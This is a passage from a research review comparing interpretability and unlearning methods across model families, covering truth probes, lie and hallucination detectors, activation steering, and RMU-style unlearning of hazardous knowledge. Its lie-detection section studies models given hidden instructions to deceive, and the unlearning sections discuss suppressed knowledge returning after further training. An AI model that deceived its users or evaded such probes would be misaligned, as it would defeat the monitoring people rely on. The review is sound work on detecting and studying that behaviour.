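The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Their evidence comes from two generations of Llama, so it does not show whether the same is true of other families.

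The choice of layer could account for some of the failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on similar sentences. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, because they called true statements false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence well.

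Bao and colleagues tested only one layer in each model. For Llama 3.1 8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the model still in transition between the two patterns. In Llama 2 7B, Bao and colleagues' method for choosing a layer produced a clear choice for only one of the six topics. A deeper layer might therefore have worked better, and the difference between Llama 2 7B and the newer models could be smaller than it looks.

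Negation can reverse a probe in Qwen as well as in Llama. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Vicidomini's direction for affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones.

A probe can also fail when the type of question changes. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed the direction from wrong to right answers on ARC, a set of science questions, and on TruthfulQA. The two directions were almost at right angles in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B but overlapped somewhat in Gemma 2 2B. The ARC direction did not transfer to TruthfulQA. A probe for correct answers may therefore detect something narrower than correctness, and how much narrower could vary between families.

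### Detecting hallucinations and lies

Hallucination probes have worked well in several model families. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.952 for plain logistic regression, which matched or beat 12 more complicated designs. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares probes with detectors that sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. The best probe beat the best of these detectors by at least 0.367 AUROC on every dataset for each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. However, the detectors were a weak baseline, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and they therefore never scored above 0.633.

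A more demanding baseline is a classifier that uses only the text. If it does as well as the probe, there is little reason to look inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, made this comparison for lie detection in four large models. Each model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asked it whether a statement was true. The text-only classifier was given the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction. The full version was also given the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and its activations at six depths. Both classifiers were trained on 3,000 transcripts.

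| Model | AUROC, text only | AUROC, with activations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.798 | 0.989 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.855 | 0.998 | 0.143 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.877 | 0.989 | 0.112 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.925 | 0.994 | 0.069 |

Lies are nearly equally easy to detect in all four models when the detector has access to activations. That access improves detection almost three times as much for Mistral as for Gemma, because Gemma's lies are easier to spot from the text alone. A study that reported only the improvement could mislead readers into thinking that Mistral's activations reveal more than Gemma's.

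The text-only scores are probably lower than they could be, because the classifier used only token counts and ignored word order. The scores with activations may overstate how well the probe detects lying, because the instruction to deceive was in the model's context. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may pick up traces of that instruction in the activations.

They also tested the same probes, without retraining, on lies that arose in other ways. In one test, the model gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it falsely denied knowing the answer to such a question. In a third, it contradicted its usual description of itself. Not every model had data for every test.

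| Type of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| False denial of knowledge | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| False denial, compared only with other denials | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
| False self-description | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

The models performed almost identically on the original task, but here Qwen is far ahead on the first two rows. Its lead on denials of knowledge disappears in the third row, where every reply denies knowledge, so content no longer helps identify the lies. Qwen's probe may therefore have been responding partly to the content of the replies.

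More training data did not reliably help. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts improved detection of Qwen's wrong choices and Gemma's false self-descriptions but made detection of Mistral's wrong choices much worse. The probe may have become too specialized in the type of lie it was trained on.

*Rift* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, in which a deception probe trained on one family detects lies in another, even when the model has a different reason to lie. Some of this transfer could come from reply length, because honest and deceptive replies can differ in length and a control for length gave mixed results across families.

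### The best layer to read is not the best to steer

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe works best. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on three models that accept text, audio and images. They added a steering vector for joy at four layers, with a relative strength of 0.12 at each. A separate classifier then estimated the probability that the model's text expressed joy. The table shows how much steering raised this probability and which single layers were best for reading and steering emotions, counting from 0.

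| Model | Change in joy | 95% interval | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (28 layers) | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) | +0.415 | 0.289 to 0.536 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (36 layers) | +0.022 | −0.064 to 0.122 | 10 | 19 |

In every model, the best layers for reading and steering were at least seven layers apart. In Qwen, the best layer for reading was the last one, where information about the emotion has built up but no later layer can act on an added vector. Logit lens results fit this explanation, since the word for the emotion typically entered the 50 most likely tokens at layer 23, after the best layer for steering.

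Wang and colleagues say that steering in the right region is about 26 times as effective as steering at the best layer for reading, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. When they steered Qwen at one layer at a time, the effect was 0.152 at layer 18 and 0.021 at layer 27, a ratio of about seven. The intervals for both effects include zero, so this ratio is also very uncertain. Probe accuracy was still some guide to where steering works, since its correlation with the steering effect across layers was between 0.36 and 0.55.

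The best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend steering in the middle-to-late layers. This is a reasonable place to start, but steering at four such layers had almost no effect in MiniCPM. Wang and colleagues report that result for one strength and one set of layers, so other settings might work. If steering does barely work in MiniCPM, the position of its best steering layer is also uncertain.

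### Do families differ more in what can be read or in what can be changed?

At first, model families seem to vary far more in how they respond to steering than in how well probes work on them. The four lie detectors that used activations scored within 0.01 of each other, while the same method of steering toward joy had a large effect in two models and none in a third.

This comparison is unfair to steering, because training adapts a probe's weights to each model and researchers often pick the best layer for each model. Steering is often tested with settings chosen for another model. Near-perfect probe scores can also hide differences between models. With 100 transcripts instead of 3,000, the lie detectors' scores ranged from 0.90 for Mistral to 0.98 for Qwen.

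The contrast shrinks when researchers tune steering for each model. Wu and colleagues could steer all 17 models in their audit to a significant extent once they had chosen the layer and strength for each. Results for refusal were similar in the 11 models with the sentiment probe. When the researchers added each model's refusal direction halfway through its layers, the highest refusal rate on harmless requests ranged from 0% to 100% across models. When they used the best of three depths for each model, nine models reached at least 88%, and the other two reached 50% and 20%. This is similar to the sentiment probe, which also worked well in nine models and less well in two.

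Model families therefore probably differ more in what steering can change than in what probes can read, but much of the apparent gap arises because steering is more sensitive to its settings. Some of the gap seems to remain after tuning, since Da Silva and colleagues still found many combinations of model and task in which function vectors did not work. Measuring what remains would require probing and steering the same concepts in many families, tuning both methods for each model, and testing the probes on new kinds of data.

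## Why does an unlearning method work on one model and fail on another?

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the best-known unlearning method that works through activations, has succeeded on models from several developers, but with very different settings. The wrong setting can make a model look immune to it. Unlearning retrains the model, so each new combination of settings requires another training run, which makes it tempting to reuse the settings that worked on an earlier model.

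### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and a test of hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Successful unlearning should bring a model's accuracy on these questions close to 25% without changing its accuracy on general exams such as MMLU.

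RMU needs two collections of text. The forget text covers the hazardous subjects, and the retain text, taken from Wikipedia, stands for everything the model should still know. Training then works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout.
2. The model reads forget text, and the loss measures how far its activations at that layer are from c·u, where the coefficient c sets the length of the target.
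3. The model and a frozen copy of the original both read retain text, and the loss measures how far apart their activations are.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it to reduce both distances.

If h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the frozen copy, the full loss is

loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over retain tokens.

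The weight α determines how heavily the loss penalizes changes on ordinary text. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 20, so the target is (12, 16). A forget activation of (−6, 8) adds 18² + 8² = 388 to the loss. If the activation on a piece of ordinary text has drifted from (5, 6) to (5.1, 6), the squared distance is 0.01, but multiplying it by α = 1,200 adds 12 to the loss. Training can therefore move the forget activation a long way only if the ordinary activation barely changes.

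RMU uses a random direction, which would be the control in a steering experiment. An earlier version steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that it worked because it increased the norm of the activations, and that a random direction worked just as well. Their experiments suggest that later layers have trouble processing activations with unusually large norms.

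### The original settings

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three chat models: Zephyr 7B (a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B), Yi 34B from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral AI. The table shows the settings they used and each model's accuracy, in percent, before and after unlearning.

| Model | Layer | c | α | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
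| Zephyr 7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The three models have similar results with very different settings. The largest coefficient is 46 times the smallest, and the largest α is more than four times the smallest. The layer numbers also differ, but Yi 34B has 60 layers and the other two models have 32, so all three chosen layers are between a fifth and a quarter of the way through their models.

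Zephyr and Mixtral both descend from Mistral AI's models and use the same layer, but their values of c are at opposite ends of the range, so the developer doesn't explain the difference. It is also unclear how much of the difference is necessary, and a smaller coefficient might have worked on Mixtral too. Li and colleagues describe a search over layers and training steps and say that they tuned α, but they give only the final values for c.

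Accuracy fell only slightly on MMLU overall, but it fell more on subjects close to the material being unlearned. On MMLU's virology questions, Yi's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 22.3% and Mixtral's from 50.0% to 34.3%. RMU therefore removed some legitimate knowledge from both models, and more from Yi.

### Why one coefficient does not suit every layer

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to Zephyr at each layer from 3 to 31, keeping c at 6.5. The method worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31.

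The proposed explanation is the length of the activations, which tends to grow with depth. In the early layers, activations on forget text started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training, and the loss converged. In the later layers, activations were already longer than 6.5, their length barely changed, and the loss did not converge.

Suppose an activation has length 2 at an early layer. A target of length 6.5 is more than three times as long, so RMU stretches the activation. If the activation has length 50 at a later layer, the same target is 13% as long, so the loss pushes the model to shrink it. Shrinking all forget activations to the same short vector would in principle also destroy the information in them, but training did not get that far, and Dang and colleagues do not fully explain why.

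Unlearning at a later layer may also require a larger change to the activations. Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to an activation in Zephyr, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then measured the change in each later layer's output relative to the size of that output. In all three models, this relative change was smaller in deeper layers, but its size varied between models.

Their solution, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed target length c with a multiple of the activation's original length:

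forget loss = average of ‖h − β‖h₀‖u‖² over forget tokens.

With β = 5, the target lengths in the example become 10 and 250, so the model has to stretch the activation at both layers. This is the same idea as setting relative instead of absolute strength in steering. A researcher still has to choose β by trial and error, but no longer has to search for a new c at every layer.

On Zephyr, Adaptive RMU reduced biosecurity accuracy by a further 13.1% on average at layers 3 to 10 and 15.6% at layers 11 to 31. At layer 7, where ordinary RMU already worked well, it lowered biosecurity accuracy from 28.8% to 23.7%, but MMLU also fell, from 56.8% to 55.0%. Raising the coefficient c in ordinary RMU also improved forgetting and lowered MMLU, so some of Adaptive RMU's gain may come from pushing the activations harder.

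### The same method on three more models

Dang and colleagues also tested Adaptive RMU on Yi 6B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using β = 5 for all three. Each model has 32 layers, so a layer number refers to the same relative depth in each. The table shows biosecurity accuracy in percent after unlearning at selected layers.

| Layer | Yi 6B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 |
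| 3 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 35.2 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| 7 | 26.1 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| 8 | 63.3 | 33.7 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 26.1 |
| 13 | 26.0 | 65.2 | 37.7 |
| 17 | 30.3 | 35.5 | 27.4 |
| 25 | 39.2 | 69.6 | 57.5 |
| 31 | 64.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 |

A researcher who tried only layer 10 would conclude that the method works on Yi and Mistral but not on Llama. At layer 8, Yi would seem to be the exception. At layer 7, the method works on all three models and lowers each one's MMLU score by 2.0 to 3.5 points. In this experiment, the apparent difference between families comes mostly from which layers are suitable for each model.

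Scaling by length does not remove that difference. On Llama, the method fails from layer 10 to layer 14, where biosecurity accuracy stays near 60% or above, but it works at earlier and later layers. Activation length cannot easily explain this, because the target is always five times as long as the original activation. Yi's result at layer 8 looks more like an unlucky training run, since accuracy is about 26% at layers 7 and 9. Repeated runs with different random vectors would show which of these irregularities are real.

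Zephyr is the only model for which Dang and colleagues report results at every layer for both versions of RMU. So there is good evidence that scaling by length helps across the layers of one model, but much less that it helps the method generalize to new model families.

The choice of retain text can matter more than the choice of model. When Dang and colleagues used ordinary biology papers and code as the retain text instead of Wikipedia, Adaptive RMU left Zephyr's biosecurity accuracy above 60% at 26 of the 29 layers tested. At layer 7, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 23.7% with Wikipedia. The new retain text shared much more vocabulary with the forget text, so the two halves of the loss probably pulled similar activations in opposite directions.

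### Methods that work on outputs

Other unlearning methods never refer to activations. Negative preference optimization (NPO), as *TULIP* (2026) describes it, treats the answers in the forget set as bad examples and trains the model to make them less likely than they were in the original model. If p is the probability of such an answer in the model being trained and p₀ is its probability in the original, the loss in the simplest setting is

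loss = 2 log(1 + p/p₀).

At the start of training p equals p₀, and the loss is about 1.39. Once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, the loss is 0.19, and making the answer even less likely reduces the loss only slightly. This limits the damage compared with gradient ascent, an older method that keeps pushing down the probability of the forget text. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average log-probability per token, so that long and short answers count equally.

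NPO has no target layer and no coefficient measured in units of activation length, so it cannot fail the way RMU did at Zephyr's later layers. But its own settings, including the learning rate and the weight on retained text, may also need to change from one model to another.

Output-based methods also have weaknesses that appear in more than one model family. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tests gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. How much each model seemed to forget depended heavily on the question's format. A method can therefore seem to fail to generalize when only the question format has changed.

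### Does the ranking of methods hold across models?

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) ran five methods on both Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B. The methods were RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM and OrthoGrad, all of which retrain the model. They added 100 "boundary" questions for each subject, on safe topics close to the hazardous ones. The table shows percent accuracy on the biology test. Lower is better in the WMDP columns and higher is better in the others.

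| Method | Llama: WMDP | Llama: MMLU | Llama: boundary | Zephyr: WMDP | Zephyr: MMLU | Zephyr: boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69 | 60 | 100 | 66 | 59 | 98 |
| RMU | 25 | 40 | 26 | 32 | 58 | 47 |
| ELM | 33 | 54 | 48 | 27 | 53 | 28 |
| NPO | 29 | 49 | 36 | 25 | 42 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 37 | 29 | 46 | 47 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 54 | 38 | 31 | 53 | 36 |

The ranking of unlearning methods by how well they preserve general knowledge differs between Zephyr and Llama. Of the five methods, RMU ranks first on Zephyr, where it lowers MMLU by about 1 point, but fourth on Llama, where the drop is about 20. ELM and OrthoGrad are much more consistent, with drops of about 6 points on each model. NPO lowers MMLU by 11 points on Llama and 16 on Zephyr, and SimNPO by 23 and 11, so a method that does not act on activations can still be inconsistent.

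Some of these differences arise because the methods removed different amounts of hazardous knowledge. RMU reduced Llama's accuracy on the hazardous questions to chance but left Zephyr's above it. SimNPO has the best boundary score on Zephyr mainly because it removed so little. A fairer comparison would tune each method to reach the same WMDP accuracy on both models before comparing side effects.

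RMU's large loss on Llama seems avoidable. Dang and colleagues report that Adaptive RMU at layer 7 brought Llama 3 8B's score on the biosecurity questions to 29.3% and lowered its MMLU score by only 2 points. The two experiments used different versions of the method, but together they suggest that the first used the wrong settings for Llama. Zephyr also had an advantage because RMU's developers had tuned the method on it. Three papers report MMLU scores for Zephyr after RMU that are within one point of each other.

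In the cybersecurity test, RMU reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy to 23%, which is no better than guessing. Llama's near-chance score on the hazardous questions is not evidence of selective forgetting, because the model could no longer answer ordinary questions either.

Other benchmarks cover more methods but provide less evidence about model families. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. SimNPO had the highest overall score at 0.53, followed by RMU at 0.52, while NPO scored only 0.15. Because this is a single ranking, it cannot show whether the order would change from one family to another.

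The ranking of unlearning methods depends heavily on how their scores are combined. Dorna and colleagues used the harmonic mean of three scores, for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness, so one very low score sharply reduces a method's overall result. A method called GradDiff came last because its privacy score was 0.003, but it would come second with an ordinary average of the same scores. A researcher has to check that a ranking holds under different formulas before asking whether it generalizes to other models.

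TOFU and WMDP also test different kinds of unlearning. Removing a few recently learned facts may need only a small change to a model's weights, whereas knowledge of hazardous biology is spread across much of what the model learned in pretraining. This difference, as well as the differences between the models, could explain why SimNPO succeeds on TOFU but does poorly on WMDP.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) made the widest comparison across models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, running 12 methods on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Zephyr 7B and Qwen3 32B. To measure what each method changed inside the model, they compared how sensitive the model's prediction loss on a given text was to each weight they examined, before and after unlearning. A precise method should change these sensitivities a great deal for hazardous text, less for safe text on the same subject, and hardly at all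 for general text.

Ataee and Triantafillou sorted the results into four classes: no real change, change concentrated on the hazardous text, at least as much change on neighbouring safe text as on the hazardous text, and change everywhere. The same method could fall into different classes on different models and benchmarks, so they conclude that the pattern of change depends on the combination of method, model and texts.

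Some of these shifts between classes may be noise. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.1% for hazardous text and 6.0% for neighbouring text, so it counted as concentrated. Adaptive RMU changed them by 6.4% and 6.6%, so it did not. Each figure for neighbouring text is uncertain by more than a percentage point, which is enough to reverse either label. The implementation also differs from the original, because Ataee and Triantafillou trained small add-on matrices across all layers, whereas Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers.

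The evidence about model families is thin. Zephyr appears in most of these comparisons, usually with one or two Llama models. None of the four studies that applied RMU to several models included Gemma, and the only Qwen model did not go through the full set of benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that three rival methods did badly on Zephyr, but did not try them on Yi or Mixtral, where the methods might have done better.

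### Hidden or removed?

A low score on hazardous questions can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it still has the knowledge but no longer uses it when asked directly. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) concludes that multiple-choice tests measure unlearning only partially and adds questions that require a written answer.

Low scores can also hide differences between methods. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), RMU and six versions of gradient ascent and NPO all brought Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy to between 25% and 27% in a first round of questions. In one version of the second round, accuracy was 32% for RMU but between 59% and 72% for the other methods. A comparison of model families based only on the first round could miss such differences.

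The evidence on RMU is mixed. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of the unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at picking out the right answers. This suggests that the information is no longer available in a simple form. But RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. In a separate experiment on Mistral 7B, further training brought the suppressed knowledge back.

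That experiment used Mistral because Zephyr, which had already been instruction-tuned, was difficult to train further on plain text. The result therefore applies to one base model. Whether knowledge returns more easily in some families than in others is a separate question from whether a method lowers their test scores. Answering it would require running the same follow-up tests on several models that had initially forgotten the same amount.

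## Do strength, layer and model size explain the variation?

Strength and layer explain a large part of the variation in steering results, because settings that suit one model often don't suit another. Model size explains much less than some studies suggest. Some published trends show steering working better as models get larger and others show it working worse, and most are based on a few models that differ in more than size.

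### Why one coefficient gives different doses

The same steering coefficient can be a large dose in one model and a small one in another, as the toy example in the first section showed. Wu and colleagues measured the length of a raw difference-of-means vector as a fraction of the activation's length in Qwen3 models of different sizes. The fraction ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 and did not steadily rise or fall with model size. The same coefficient therefore gave one model more than twice the dose it gave another in the same family.

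Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, note that activation length also varies considerably between families.

Fixing the relative strength c corrects for this. If v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the steered activation is

h' = h + c‖h‖v̂.

In the toy example, v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). With c = 0.5, steering still changes the first model's activation from (−6, 8) to (−3, 12). The second model's activation, (−60, 80), is ten times as long, so the same c now adds (30, 40) and gives (−30, 120). This is ten times the first result, so both activations change in the same proportion.

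Even relative strength is not quite a standard unit, because researchers measure ‖h‖ in different ways. Xenos and colleagues use the length of each token's own activation. Armstrong and colleagues use the median activation length at that layer on ordinary text and add a vector of the same size at every position. If the median is 20 and c is 0.4, the added vector has length 8, which makes it 80% as long as an activation of length 10 but only 20% as long as one of length 40. The same c reported in two papers can therefore describe different interventions on the same model.

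### Does steering get easier as models grow?

Wu and colleagues used Qwen3 to show that measurement choices can easily produce a trend with model size. They built steering vectors for concepts such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. Each vector was the mean activation on a few sentences about the concept minus the mean on ten neutral sentences. They added each vector while the model read neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is" and measured how the probabilities of related words changed.

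Wu and colleagues first ran the experiment to see what conclusion a default recipe would lead to. They used raw vectors, a raw coefficient and a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the target word's first token. The effect grew with each increase in model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so steering looked like an ability that emerges with scale, although no one had published that claim.

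They then replaced the metric. The new one compares each concept with a partner, such as Paris with Tokyo, and measures the change in

log p(Paris words) − log p(Tokyo words).

Suppose steering raises the probabilities of Paris and Tokyo from 0.001 to 0.01 each. The first-token metric for Paris rises by 0.009, but the new metric, the difference between the two cities, doesn't change because both rose equally. A concept passed the test if its own vector raised this difference, its partner's vector lowered it and random vectors did neither.

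With the new metric, and with the layer fixed two-thirds of the way through the model and the relative strength fixed at 1, the pass rate was erratic and lower in most of the larger models. This is weak evidence of an opposite trend, because the test used only eight concepts, so a pass rate of 25% means two concepts.

Finally, Wu and colleagues expanded the test to 24 concepts and chose the layer and strength separately for each model. They split the concepts into four groups, used three to find the best setting and scored it on the fourth, so that chance success on the concepts used to choose a setting would not inflate its score.

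| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed settings | Pass rate, selected settings | Mean effect, selected settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

With selected settings, steering had a significant effect in every model. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. This trend is not significant, but the interval does not rule out a moderate one.

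Even a slope at the top of the interval would have a small effect compared with the other differences between these models. Model size doubles about 4.5 times between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so a slope of 0.31 per doubling adds up to 1.4, and the top of the interval adds up to 3.3. The 1.7B and 4B models, which are adjacent in size, differ by 10.3. Alibaba trained each size separately, so such jumps could come from the training runs as well as from size.

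The interval also understates how uncertain the effect of size is. Wu and colleagues calculated it by resampling concepts, which leaves out variation between models. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, 0.30, but its 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3. Five models are too few to detect a moderate trend.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the original trend depended on the combination of raw units, the first-token metric and a fixed operating point, and that correcting any one of them removes it. Their evidence is strongest for the metric. Using the new metric, they found no significant trend with either raw or relative strength, at either fixed or selected settings. Because all four tests used the new metric, they don't show whether correcting only the units or only the operating point would also remove the trend.

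The lack of a significant trend is also weak evidence here. With raw units and fixed settings, the slope was 0.22, and its interval, from −0.02 to 0.62, barely included zero. With both corrected, the slope was 0.31 and the interval ran from −2.87 to +4.05. The corrections made the estimate less certain but no smaller. This comparison used half as many prompts as the main experiment, which partly explains the wide intervals.

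The audit gives firmer evidence about layer and strength. Every Qwen3 model did best about 80% of the way through its layers, so the fixed layer had been too early for all of them. This was the deepest of the three depths searched, but a separate sweep up to 90% also favoured late layers. The effect rose with strength, then fell as the vector began to disrupt the model's predictions, and the strength at which it peaked varied between models.

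A large effect on word probabilities doesn't guarantee usable text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Paris vector at a relative strength of 0.2 produced a fluent story with the Eiffel Tower in view. At 0.35, the model mostly repeated "Parisian". Four of the five strengths in the Qwen3 search were above 0.35. The audit therefore shows that a suitable vector can shift word probabilities in every model, but it doesn't show that the text can stay usable in every model when this happens.

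### Evidence that larger models are harder to steer

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, report that steering becomes less effective as models grow. They tested the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2's chat model on harmful requests with two possible answers, one of which refused. They added a refusal vector at one layer at a time, measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed, and recorded the largest effect for each model. They summarized the results with the curve

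y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x),

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Almost all of the decline comes between the two smaller models. From 13B to 70B, the size increases more than fivefold and the effect falls by only 0.01.

Ali and colleagues fitted the curve's three adjustable parameters to results from three models. A curve of this form can pass exactly through any three values that fall as size increases, so the good fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential. Testing that would require at least one more model size. For a small model with 1 billion parameters, the curve also gives a value of 1.66, which is impossible if y is a change in probability.

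Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because they do more computation after it. Steering strength is a simpler possible explanation. They set the length of each vector to the average length of the individual differences used to compute it, without adjusting it to the length of the model's activations. If this length was a smaller fraction of the activation in the 70B model, steering would have had less effect there even if the model was just as steerable. They leave testing stronger vectors to future work.

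The behaviour being steered may also matter. In all three models, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues suspect that safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. If the larger models started closer to that limit, steering them towards refusal would have a smaller measured effect.

The best layer for steering refusal was about 40% of the way through the Llama 2 models, compared with about 80% in the Qwen3 audit. The difference may come from the task as much as from the models. A Paris vector added near the end can directly make Paris-related words more likely, but a refusal vector may need to pass through more of the later layers before it can affect how the model answers.

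A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a different kind of limit in Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is and steered toward answering "owl" instead of the correct answer, "falcon". The steering vector was the difference between the activations on "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each strength, the experiment measured how often the model answered "owl" and how well it did on five simple coding questions. The usable range is the set of strengths at which the model gives the false answer but can still write code.

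This range was narrower in larger models, and the largest models became incoherent before producing "owl". The same pattern appeared among the three smaller models on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet. Because the method increases the strength until the model breaks down, a difference in activation length should not by itself make a model look impossible to steer, as it could in a comparison at one fixed coefficient.

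The results may still depend more on how firmly each model encodes the fact being tested than on how easily the model can be steered. A larger model probably encodes the fact that a caracara is a falcon more firmly, so a false answer requires stronger steering. The post presents this as the main explanation and suggests that larger models store facts more redundantly across layers. Each vector also came from a single pair of words, so it probably captured much besides the intended concept. In the comments, a researcher using a different steering method reports no clear obstacle to scaling in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

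Nguyen and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 and found the opposite. Steering towards faithful reasoning worked in the 12B model but not in the 4B model, though they tested few steering strengths. The larger model was easier to steer on one task and harder on another, so neither result supports a general rule about size.

Results from the largest models in Wu and colleagues' audit partly support the idea that steering weakens with size. The mean effect was 11.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 13.1 in Llama 3.2 3B and 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. It was 13.1 in Qwen3 14B and 4.9 in Qwen3 32B. Gemma 2 shows no such drop, with 21.0 for the 9B model and 22.9 for the 27B model.

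Wu and colleagues searched fewer settings on the larger models, so they do not treat these numbers as a size trend. They tried three layers and five strengths on the Qwen3 models up to 14B, but only two layers and three strengths on models of 24B and above. The lowest strength they tried on the large models was 0.5, so the search would have missed the best setting for any that responded best to 0.25. The large models also ran at reduced numerical precision, but that seems to matter little, since Qwen3 32B had an effect of 4.9 at one precision and 4.3 at the other.

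A better test would search equally carefully in models of different sizes that share their training data, as the Pythia series does.

### What remains after rescaling

In their refusal experiments, Armstrong and colleagues found that models need different relative strengths, so differences in activation length can't be the whole explanation. They added each model's own refusal direction to its activations at relative strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. They then looked for the lowest strength at which the model refused at least half of a set of harmless prompts, such as a request to name three programming jobs.

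The table shows this working strength for ten models. The last three columns give the highest refusal rate at any strength with the vector added a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model.

| Model | Working strength | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 38% | 88% | 41% |
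| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.2 | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.4 | 58% | 94% | 97% |

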